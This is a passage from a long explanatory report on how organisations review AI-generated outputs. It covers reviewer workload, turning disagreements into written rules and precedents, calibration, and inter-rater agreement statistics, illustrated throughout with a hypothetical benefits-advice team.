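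There are also less worrying explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. I find it hard to choose between these explanations from the published data. The company's figures don't include a miss rate, which a team would have to measure directly to find out.

The company is also unusual because it put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new code repositories, and announced a target that counted only output. The researchers regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Software has automated tests, and a developer can undo a bad change within minutes of finding it, but the benefits team has neither safeguard for a letter that tells a client not to apply. The flat reversal rate therefore offers that team little reassurance, but any team will have more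 work per reviewer if volume grows 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grows only 1.5 times.

### Review rates in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so researchers can study many projects at once. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 repositories (project folders) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

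The results on coverage are less alarming than the company's. People reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI throughout the period. The monthly rate for changes with traces of AI was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each project by its number of contributors instead of its number of changes. In June 2026, the rates were 78.8% without traces and 71.2% with them when weighted by changes, and 78.2% and 78.1% when weighted by contributors. A few projects with very many AI-written changes probably account for most of the difference.

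In early 2024, reviewers wrote about 4 comments per 1,000 lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for code changes without traces of AI and to 36% for changes with them.

The size of the changes explains much of this drop. By our calculation from the published monthly totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, or about 770 with AI traces. Comments per reviewed change fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to about 1.1, with or without AI traces. That is a much smaller fall than the per-line figures suggest. A longer change doesn't always need more comments, because the line totals include generated files, which nobody needs to comment on line by line. Still, reviewers had considerably more to read and wrote somewhat less about it, which resembles what happened at the company.

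Bodkin and colleagues use these figures to argue for their proposed remedy, in which independent auditors question developers about work they have approved. But they warn that a change in such measures doesn't prove that people have stopped understanding the code.

The data also include 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which the researchers call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. The decline was smaller in a fixed set of active repositories. The researchers did not classify the content of the changes, so the decline could mean that the biggest producers overwhelm their reviewers or that they submit many routine updates that need little review.

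*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular repositories. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them, and only 15.9% showed any human participation. These figures are easy to misread as evidence that hardly anyone checks what agents write.

In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with people, however, human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agent-written changes and 30.8% for human-written ones. So the low overall figure depends a lot on which repositories are in the sample. Duma and colleagues also had to count a change without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it, whereas Bodkin and colleagues would count a silent approval as a review. That may explain much of the gap between their figures for human-written code, which are about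 30% for Duma and colleagues and about 80% for Bodkin and colleagues.

The content of the comments did differ. On agent-written changes, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A person who tells an agent to fix a test has taken part in the review, but hasn't necessarily judged whether the change is right.

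Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much bigger gap. Of the merged changes that people submitted with an AI agent's help, 79% had no comment or review from anyone except the submitter and automated tools, compared with 19.8% of those written without AI. But the most automated changes, which agents submitted from their own accounts, were the most likely to get human feedback. Fewer than 2% of those merged lacked it. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for easy tasks that need little discussion, but they did not test this.

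None of these three studies measured how much work was waiting for each reviewer, so they can't show that a full queue caused the thin reviews. Many projects may also have had no procedure to abandon. Gao and colleagues looked for guidance on AI agents in the documents of 145 repositories and found it in 19.

### Hand washing on a busy ward

Hospitals offer a more direct test of workload because their rule on cleaning hands is simple, and observers or sensors can record whether staff follow it. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, by Dai, Milkman and colleagues, covers 4,157 staff in 35 American hospitals over three years, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Electronic tags recorded whether staff cleaned their hands as they entered and left patients' rooms.

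Staff complied about 43% of the time in the first hour of work and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary on an American health agency's website. Compliance dropped more on more intense shifts. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Taking a Break Could Mean Life or Death* attributes the decline to fatigue, but the larger drops on intense shifts could result from either fatigue or lack of time. The cause matters for a review team because a tired reviewer needs a break, while an overloaded one needs fewer answers to check.

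*The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* found something like a threshold. Compliance stayed at about 40% until there were 30 occasions an hour on which staff should have cleaned their hands, then fell by about 1% for each additional occasion per hour. The researchers conclude that campaigns to improve compliance may not work above this limit, because staff cannot fit in the cleaning and still do everything else. If review works in a similar way, reminding overloaded reviewers of the procedure would achieve little. The mix of staff complicates the finding, because doctors and other non-nursing staff made up more of the occasions at busier times, and they complied less than nurses at every level of workload.

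In both studies, compliance was only around 40% even when staff were fresh or the ward was quiet. If most people break a rule even in good conditions, the rule has problems that extra capacity won't solve. The benefits team could check its own procedure for this by measuring how often reviewers open the sources on its quietest days.

People may be less likely to follow a procedure when it protects someone else rather than themselves. *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, an observational study of 712 occasions in four intensive care units, found that staff complied on 61.7% of occasions when cleaning their hands protected them and 42.5% of occasions when it protected the patient. The two kinds of occasion also differ in other ways, such as whether the hands feel dirty, so self-interest may not fully explain the gap. But reviewers of AI outputs are nearly always protecting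 someone else, often someone they will never meet.

Hand washing takes seconds, needs no judgement and interrupts the main job, whereas checking is the reviewer's main job. The percentages therefore don't apply to review. But both cases involve a brief step that seems to make no difference most times someone skips it.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination is closer to the review of AI outputs. An examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions, and decides whether the claim meets the legal requirements. At the US Patent and Trademark Office, examiners who move up a pay grade get fewer hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* uses this to study the effect of time, following individual examiners through a series of promotions. Each promotion cut the allotted hours by roughly 10% to 15%, and examiners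 at the top grade had about half as long as those at the bottom.

After such promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at one of the highest grades had a 29% higher grant rate than examiners seven grades below. Frakes and Wasserman argued that doubling the time all examiners get would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This is a projection from differences between grades, and nobody has tested it by doubling the time.

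Promoted examiners are also more experienced, and experience rather than reduced time might explain the result. Written Description (2014), a patent-law blog whose author discussed the paper at a conference, cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that experienced examiners grant more patents. Following the same examiners over time rules out one version of this objection, that lenient examiners stay in the job longer. Experience also builds up gradually, while allotted hours drop on the day of promotion, so a jump in grants at that point would suggest that time is the cause. But promotion may bring other changes on the same day, such as less supervision, and these are harder to rule out.

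A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because examiners with little time might be granting patents that colleagues with more time wrongly refuse. Frakes and Wasserman's argument that the extra patents are bad relies on the evidence of lower quality and on the assumption, which I think is fair, that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

Patent examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, nearly 300 times as long as the benefits team spends on an answer, yet time pressure evidently still affects their checks. The pressure depends on how much time they have compared with how much the search requires.

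The law also makes approval the default for patent examiners. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an application is presumed to meet the requirements when it arrives, so an examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. If time runs out before the examiner finds one, the applicant gets the patent. A review tool in which approval takes one click and rejection needs an explanation has much the same default, whether or not anyone intended it. The benefits team could reverse it by requiring reviewers to attach the relevant line of the rules before they approve an amount. Unchecked answers would then stay visible in the queue, although a hurried reviewer might still paste in a line without reading it.

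## How do difficult cases become a better written standard?

Reviewers with plenty of time will still disagree about an output if the written standard has no rule for it, as with the missing deadline in the benefits team. Whoever wrote the standard could have thought of deadlines, but nobody can list in advance everything an answer might omit or distort, and a new version of the AI system may fail in ways the old one never did.

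### Criteria that change during grading

People partly work out what they want from AI outputs by judging them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this in nine people with experience building software on language models. The researchers gave them a model's answers about 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria, asked them to mark outputs as good or bad, and looked for automatic checks that matched their marks. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

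Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, first rejected any answer that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, in which grading outputs helps people work out the criteria they need for grading.

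The participants also interpreted the same words differently. They all had a criterion against hashtags. One took it to mean that the model should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing "#Nike", while another wanted Nike in the answer without the symbol. A team with that criterion in its standard would in effect have two rules and might not notice for months.

This was a small study of volunteers who had answered a Twitter post about this problem. They wrote their own criteria in under an hour. A review team's criteria may change less, because the team usually applies a standard that others have already worked on. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have produced stable criteria, because the volunteers changed them in response to the model's outputs, and replacing the model changes those outputs. They point out that teachers also amend their marking rubrics as common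 errors appear, and then regrade earlier work.

One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Teams usually want this consistency in day-to-day reviewing, but it hides the reviewer's doubt about the standard. The benefits team could let reviewers apply the rule as written and flag any case they doubt for discussion.

### Criteria that follow the outputs shown

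Changing the criteria isn't always an improvement. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) ask whether people are discovering what they want when they revise their criteria, or fitting the criteria to the outputs in front of them. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had sought help from such professionals. Each participant read three requests to an AI model, such as one for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each request and revised their criteria or added new ones.

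Some of the new criteria addressed real gaps. One dietitian added a criterion excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended diets she considered unsuitable. Other criteria described features that the answers already had. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting when they had seen only the requests, but wrote an average of 1.4 each after seeing the answers. The criteria from experts and lay users also became more similar, as did those from five AI models that the researchers put through the same two stages.

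The study can't fully separate the criteria participants discovered from those they copied from the AI system's answers, because everyone saw the same answers and no group revised its criteria without seeing any. A dietitian who asks for a bulleted list after seeing one may have recognised a good idea or only copied the format. Either way, a rule that requires what the system already does will catch few faults, and if the system always leaves something out, reading its answers won't prompt anyone to ask for it.

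Notes that reviewers make before opening the AI's draft help guard against this too. The benefits team can also test each new rule on answers other than the one that prompted it.

### Choosing cases and judging them alone

Suppose the six benefits reviewers hold a weekly specification clinic on six cases. Each reviewer first judges the cases alone, which takes 24 minutes at the usual 4 minutes per case, and the group then discusses them for 36 minutes, or 6 minutes per case. The clinic takes six hours of the team's reviewing time, enough to check 90 of the 2,700 answers it can check in a week. None of the studies in this section compared teams with and without clinics, so the argument for holding them relies on evidence about their separate parts.

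The best cases to discuss are ones that might expose a problem with the standard. They include outputs on which two reviewers disagreed, questions that a reviewer passed to a senior colleague, exceptions, and near misses, where somebody caught a fault after approval but before it did harm. Teams can find disagreements only if two people sometimes check the same output. Some faults would get past every reviewer, and teams learn of these only through complaints or later checks, so they should draw cases from those sources too. Because the cases are unusual, they don't show how often reviewers make mistakes.

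Each reviewer first judges the cases independently and writes down a verdict, the rule behind it, and a reason. The reason matters even when everyone agrees. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds and gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous. They also tended to see long answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were relevant. If two benefits reviewers reject a letter, one because it omits a deadline and the other because it seems short, they will probably disagree about the next short but complete letter.

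The chair then reveals all the verdicts at once. Otherwise the most senior person may speak first and the others may adjust their views, much as the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' study moved towards the labels a language model had suggested. A senior reviewer can still dominate the discussion afterwards, but written verdicts make that influence visible. If four people wrote "approve" and all of them switch after the team leader speaks, the chair can ask which argument changed their minds. It also helps if the most junior reviewer explains their verdict first.

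The clinic doesn't have to reach full agreement. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* still disagreed about fine points of meaning after three rounds, even though the researchers had simplified the task. If a team insists on consensus, the people who were outvoted may keep quiet about objections that might have improved the rule.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Most disagreements may not need a new rule. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) built an answer key to test an AI system on the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each of the 500 questions about 100 patients, using the hospital records and without seeing each other's answers or any AI output.

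The two oncologists agreed on 326 questions and both abstained on another 29. A senior haematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, reviewed the remaining 145, settled 143, and recorded how the oncologists' responses differed. The table gives the published share of these 143 for each kind of difference, the count calculated from that share, and what a similar difference might call for in the benefits team.

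| Difference between the oncologists | Share | Count | Response in the benefits team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words or formats | 39.2% | 56 | No new rule, or a note that both forms are acceptable |
| An error or omission that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% | 52 | Feedback to the reviewer, and a rule only if the error keeps recurring |
| Different conclusions with different consequences for treatment | 8.4% | 12 | A rule if the standard allows both conclusions, feedback if one reviewer slipped |
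| Ambiguous question or evidence | 7.0% | 10 | A clearer rule, or an instruction to ask the client |
| One oncologist abstained | 5.6% | 8 | A rule on when the sources are too thin to decide |
| Correct answers at different levels of detail | 3.5% | 5 | A rule on how much detail to give |

Ambiguity, abstention and level of detail account for 23 of the 143 cases, or 16%. Even if all 12 clinically significant disagreements also came from unclear instructions, only about a quarter of the cases would call for a change in the standard. If a team wrote a rule for every disagreement, most of those rules would not fix a problem in the standard.

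The exact shares won't apply to reviews of AI outputs, because the oncologists were answering questions from patient records. They had also trained on the questions and answer format beforehand, so a team with a new standard can expect more gaps. One haematologist, who had also drafted the questions, classified all the disagreements alone.

These categories also mix cause with consequence. A misread date or a gap in the standard can each lead to a serious disagreement or a harmless one. The clinic might decide which cases to discuss first by their possible harm, and choose the remedy by their cause. The four causes from Ofqual's *Hard to Mark* work better for choosing the remedy. If a reviewer skipped a step or misread the answer, the standard is probably fine. If the client's question lacks a necessary fact, the reviewer needs permission to ask for it. The team should amend the standard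 when reviewers have read everything correctly and can still defend opposite verdicts.

Moll and colleagues then tested the AI system, and the haematologist examined the 115 questions on which its answer differed from the key. In 39 cases, both answers were defensible, and in 11, the AI system was right and the key was wrong, so 43% of the differences did not show a fault in the AI output. The haematologist knew which answers came from the system, which may have biased the judgments, but a second oncologist who independently classified 46 of the cases mostly agreed. When an output differs from the standard, the clinic should at least ask whether the standard is wrong.

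### From two verdicts to a rule

Suppose two clients ask the benefits team in December whether they qualify for a heating grant, and the AI system drafts the same answer for both. The answer states the eligibility rules correctly but omits the 31 January application deadline. One reviewer approves it, noting that every statement matches the source and that the standard has no rule on omissions. The other rejects it because the client has only a few weeks left to apply and the answer leaves out the deadline.

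Both reviewers opened the source and read it correctly, and the clients' questions contained everything needed. Their disagreement must therefore come from the standard, which lets one reviewer judge accuracy and the other usefulness. The clinic has to decide what the answers are for. The team agrees that an answer should enable a client to claim in time, so the omission is a fault. If the team could not agree, the decision owner would settle it.

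Someone proposes the rule "Answers must include all relevant deadlines." This sounds sensible, but it merely moves the disagreement to the word "relevant", since the reviewer who approved the answer could say that the client asked about eligibility and not about dates. To find such problems, the team tries the draft on three similar cases:

- A client has already applied for the grant and asks when the money will arrive.
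- A client asks about a benefit that has no closing date but pays arrears for at most three months.
- A client asks only how much the grant pays.

The reviewers again write down their verdicts separately and compare them. They agree that the first client doesn't need the deadline, but disagree about the other two. After discussion, they settle on a longer rule: "If the client may still be able to apply, and waiting could cost them money or the right to claim, the answer must give the date and say what happens after it." Under this rule, omitting the date is a fault in the second and third cases but not in the first.

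### Rules that readers interpret differently

The wording of a rule can make a large difference to whether readers agree. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied this with AI models as the readers. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five models other than Claude whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

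The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement by rewording five rules. They used a single model as the judge and told it to read each rule in 12 different ways, based on the principles that judges use to interpret statutes. One was to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. For each conversation, they measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts:

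*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of the 12 readings that lead to verdict *y*. *D* is 0 if all 12 lead to the same verdict, about 0.41 if one differs from the other 11, and 1 if they split evenly between two verdicts.

One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required it to "not promote or condone" them, and average disagreement over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A cake recipe doesn't discourage or oppose torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. Judgments under the other four rules also became much more consistent after small changes.

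The torture example also shows the risk, because the new rule is weaker. A response that describes torture without criticism might break the old rule but comply with the new one. Seven people checked the revisions, and for the five chosen versions, most saw no substantial change in meaning. But He, Nadeem and colleagues warn that more consistent verdicts do not guarantee that a rule expresses what its writer intended. The benefits team could reach almost perfect agreement using the rule "The answer must contain a date", and clients would still miss their deadlines.

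Human reviewers may not differ from one another in the same ways as these models. They share training and can ask what a rule means, but they bring habits from previous jobs. A clinic could still use the method as a simple test of a draft rule. One reviewer argues for the narrowest reading and another for the broadest, and if they reach different verdicts on a realistic case, the rule needs more work.

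The researchers also left some ambiguous rules unchanged and told all five models which method of interpretation to use. This usually reduced disagreement, although some methods worked for one rule but not another. A benefits team could do something similar by stating the purpose next to each rule. A reviewer who knows that the deadline rule is meant to help clients claim in time will have a better idea of how to handle a case that the wording doesn't quite fit.

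### Precedents and written rules

The clinic keeps the heating-grant answer as a precedent. The entry contains the client's question, the draft, the verdict, the reason and the date. It also includes the case of the client who had already applied, which shows where the rule no longer applies. Written rules are short and cover many cases, but a reviewer has to interpret them. With a precedent, the reviewer has to judge whether the new case is similar enough.

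In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) compared the two with 95 participants. Some, recruited from the readers of three Reddit forums, decided whether to keep or remove comments from one of those forums. The others rated how toxic social media posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of these raters had been the target of toxic posts, and the rest had only seen them.

Under one condition, participants had a list of written guidelines. Under the other, software found the 15 past cases most similar to the new one, and participants marked which were relevant as precedents. These precedents were binding, so the decision was the most common outcome among the marked cases, with ties going to the most similar case. Participants also gave their own verdict after reading the same cases, so the researchers could also test non-binding precedents.

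The table shows the change in accuracy compared with written guidelines, in percentage points.

| Group | Binding precedents | Own verdict after reading precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, never targeted | +16.7 | No significant difference |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | +19.1 | No significant difference |
| Coronavirus forum | +23.3 | No significant difference |
| Games forum | +16.0 | No significant difference |
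| AmItheAsshole forum | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 |

In four of the five groups, precedents brought a significant improvement only when they were binding. People in these groups seem to have been better at recognising similar cases than at reaching the verdict themselves. The pattern was reversed on the AmItheAsshole forum, where people ask strangers to judge their conduct in a quarrel. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's tolerance of doubtful comments makes rules and precedents differ less. That might explain the small gain from binding precedents, but it hardly explains why participants' own verdicts improved so much.

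The gains look less impressive given how the study defined accuracy. It counted a decision as correct if it matched what the forum's moderators had done or the group's average rating of the post. The precedents came from the same moderators and raters, so they contained information about those people's habits that no published guideline would include. This is a fair test if the aim is to decide as the community would. But in the benefits team, whether a client qualifies depends on the law, and an amount can be wrong even if reviewers have approved it many times before.

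The forum samples were also small. Participants judged items in batches of ten, and the largest gain, on the Coronavirus forum, came from a single batch. The forum guidelines were the rules each forum publishes for its members. A standard written for reviewers, with worked examples, might have been harder to improve on.

For the benefits team, this suggests using written rules where the law or the team can state the answer, as with amounts and deadlines, and precedents for questions of judgement, such as how strongly to encourage a client to appeal. Precedents might achieve little if reviewers can ignore them, so the team could require reviewers to explain why they depart from a matching one. This is a weaker form of binding than the one in the study.

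Comparing cases also takes time. Participants in the study spent 30 to 45 minutes on ten items, or roughly 3 to 4.5 minutes per item including instructions, about as long as the benefits team spends on an entire check. Showing fewer cases would be faster, but Chen and Zhang found that results became erratic when they simulated a choice among only one or three past cases. The team could therefore show precedents only when the reviewer is unsure, and use them cautiously until it has collected enough.

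### Precedents that turn out to be wrong

Binding precedents can also preserve early mistakes. If the clinic had decided in its first month that a missing deadline was acceptable, reviewers would have approved every similar answer since, and each approval would have made the decision look more established. Careful procedures don't rule out mistakes. In the myeloma study, two oncologists answered every question and a specialist settled their disagreements, but the answer key still contained at least 11 errors.

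A precedent should include its reason so that later reviewers can check whether the reason still holds. Any reviewer should be able to bring a precedent back to the clinic, and a client complaint should send it back automatically. If the team overturns a precedent, it should mark the entry as overturned, with the date, and leave it in the file so that anyone who later examines an old approval can see which rule applied at the time.

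Dates also help the team find earlier decisions that may be wrong under a new rule. The benefits team approves 451 answers a day, so it has approved about 9,000 in the four working weeks before it adopts the deadline rule. If 4% of them concern benefits with a time limit, reviewers need to recheck about 360. They only have to check whether each answer mentions the deadline, so at a minute each the job takes about six hours, or one reviewer's checking time for a day. They should start with clients whose deadline has not yet passed, because a second letter can still help them. A change in a preference about tone would give the clinic little reason to recheck old answers.

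### A standard that reviewers can still use

A clinic that adds one rule a week will have added about 50 within a year. Reviewers with 4 minutes per answer will not look through all of them, and they may miss an important rule among the minor ones. He, Nadeem and colleagues express this trade-off in the objective they set for people who write rules, which is to choose the set of rules *C* that minimises

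max *D*(*C*, *s*) + *λ* × *Ω*(*C*)

The first term is the disagreement that the rules produce in the worst case *s*. *Ω* penalises undesirable features of the text, such as length or poor readability, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. The experiments used average disagreement instead, and penalised large edits in some versions, so they did not test how long a standard can become before people stop using it. But under the formula, a new rule has to remove enough disagreement to justify the extra reading.

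The clinic can apply this without calculating anything by asking, for each proposed rule, whether an existing rule could cover the case with a few more words, and whether the problem is common or harmful enough to matter. Precedents can go into a searchable file outside the main document. Every few months, the team can remove rules that no reviewer has cited, after checking that they don't guard against something rare and serious. It can also delete rules that are too vague to apply. For amounts that change every year, a link to the official source is better than a copied figure, which goes out of date.

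Some teams also use an AI model to apply the standard before or after the human reviewer, and amending a rule may not change that model's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion but left the conversation and response unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the AI judge did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand, but that would hardly explain such low figures.

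*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a method the team can use to test its own AI checker. If an AI judge's scores fall, either the outputs have become worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated it. To find out which, the team can have the judge score a fixed set of items with human verdicts that never change. Any shift in its scores on those items must come from the judge.

The benefits team could build such a set from decided cases and run the AI checker on it before and after each amendment. Once the team adds the deadline rule, the checker should reject the heating-grant answer and others like it, and its verdicts on unrelated cases should stay the same. If it still approves the heating-grant answer, it is not applying the new rule, and human reviewers have to look for missing deadlines themselves. The set is less useful for testing people, who may remember the cases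 from the clinic.

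## How are reviewers calibrated, and does it make them more accurate?

Reviewers may apply even a clear rule about deadlines differently. If an answer gives the deadline only in its last line, one reviewer might approve it while another rejects it because a hurried client could miss the date. Calibration brings such judgements closer together. Teams usually hope it also makes reviewers more accurate, but the evidence for that is weaker.

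### A calibration round

Suppose the benefits team collects 40 AI-drafted answers, 20 of them faulty. Two senior advisers agree on a reference verdict for each answer, including any fault and the rule behind it. The six reviewers then judge all 40 answers alone and write down their reasons. The team compares their verdicts with each other and with the reference verdicts, and discusses the answers on which they differ. Afterwards, each reviewer judges a second set of 40 alone. These answers must be new because reviewers would remember the ones they had just discussed. The team uses the second set to decide who may review without a second reader.

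Mei and colleagues used a similar process to train the people who coded their 284 papers. Three contributors independently coded the same 10 papers, compared their results with those of the two lead researchers, discussed the differences one to one, and then coded 5 more papers. After three weeks of training, the contributors had reached 73% agreement and began coding alone. A lead researcher still checked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

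*Thomson* (2026), a paper on training language models, recommends filling the calibration batch with varied and borderline cases because they expose the disagreements reviewers are likely to have. But as Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times, difficult cases don't show a buyer how a system performs on an ordinary day, and they don't show how reviewers perform on one either. Faults are also far more common in the calibration batch than in the queue, and the radiologists in the mammogram study missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. A team with good calibration results therefore still needs to measure misses in live work.

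As in a specification clinic, reviewers should compare reasons as well as verdicts, because a correct verdict can rest on a shortcut. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 AI systems to investigate questions about patients' records. Accuracy fell by between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points when they gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut. Human reviewers may take fewer shortcuts, or different ones, but a team won't find out by comparing only their verdicts.

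If all six reviewers agree with each other but not with the reference verdict, the reference may be wrong. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) audited reference answers to 120 questions about hospital records and judged 56% of them defective. Software had generated most of these answers, and Stinard worked alone, so a set written by senior advisers should have far fewer defects. But even the oncologists' myeloma answer key contained errors. The benefits team should let reviewers challenge a reference verdict, and take any gap in the written standard to the specification clinic.

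The two sets together require 480 checks, nearly a full day's work for the team before the discussion, but give only a rough measure of each reviewer. Suppose reviewers may work alone if they catch at least 16 of the 20 faulty answers in the second set and wrongly reject no more than 3 of the 20 sound ones. If all faults are equally hard to catch, a reviewer who catches 80% of them in the long run has a 37% chance of catching fewer than 16. One who catches only 65% has a 12% chance of catching 16 or more. It would be sensible to give anyone near the limit another set and have a second person check their decisions in the meantime.

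### Agreement when faults are rare

To see how well two reviewers agree in ordinary work, the team gives both of them the same 100 answers from the queue.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First reviewer rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92% of the answers. But two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are two statistics that try to allow for this. Both use the formula

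(*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two statistics differ in how they estimate *p*ₑ.

In kappa, chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. Each reviewer approves 94% of answers and rejects 6%, so they would agree by chance on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%, of answers. Their observed agreement is 92%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

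AC1 assumes that reviewers guess on only some of the answers, and that a guess leads to agreement half the time. It estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of rejections. With π at 0.06, the estimated share of guesses is 22.6%, and chance agreement is half that, 11.3%. AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

The statistics differ so much because rejections are rare. If both reviewers had approved 46 answers, rejected another 46 and disagreed on the remaining eight, with each approving four, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. When nearly all verdicts are approvals, most of the agreement counts under kappa as a result of the reviewers' habit of approving, while under AC1 the lopsided verdicts count as evidence that they seldom had to guess.

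Each statistic can mislead a team that reports it alone. If the two reviewers stopped reading and each rejected a random 6% of answers, we would expect a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.87, hardly lower than before. A team would notice the random verdicts from kappa, but kappa depends heavily on a few rejections. If both reviewers had rejected one of the eight answers they split on, it would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42.

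The same thing happens with real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from peer reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. People wrote some of the reviews and AI models wrote the others. For 27 of the papers, two scientists rated each criticism independently.

| Question about the criticism | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
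|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it, on three levels? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Measured by kappa, the scientists agreed most about significance and least about evidence. On the other two measures, they agreed more about evidence than about significance. Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because most criticisms received the same verdict, and they describe its values for correctness and evidence as "almost perfect". This seems generous, because the kappa figures imply that random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 80% of the time on correctness and 86% on evidence.

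A team should therefore report the whole table, with both statistics if it wants a summary. The rejections matter most when the reviewers' job is to stop faults. In the invented example, 10 answers were rejected by at least one reviewer, but only 2 of them were rejected by both. For the other 8, the client's outcome depends on which reviewer happens to open the answer.

The team should also calculate agreement before anyone discusses the cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people independently labelled whether AI responses inappropriately agreed with the user, then discussed the conflicting cases and finalised their labels. The paper reports 93.71% pairwise agreement on the finalised labels, which doesn't show how consistently the three would judge new responses alone.

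Many published evaluations don't report agreement between annotators. Of the papers in Mei and colleagues' analysis that used more than one annotator, only 51% reported it. Only 22% of all 284 papers described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements, such as training or a pilot study. When a paper doesn't describe one, readers have little basis for deciding whether its annotators understood the task in the same way.

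### Ability and threshold

Agreement doesn't show which reviewer is right, so the team also needs to compare each reviewer's verdicts with the reference verdicts. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, while a colleague catches 80% and wrongly rejects 24%. The two are about equally good at telling faulty answers from sound ones, even though the colleague seems more vigilant.

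Signal detection theory explains why. Each answer arouses some degree of suspicion in a reviewer, and faulty answers arouse more on average, although the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects an answer if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, we can measure ability by the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. This distance is called *d*′ ("d prime"):

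*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

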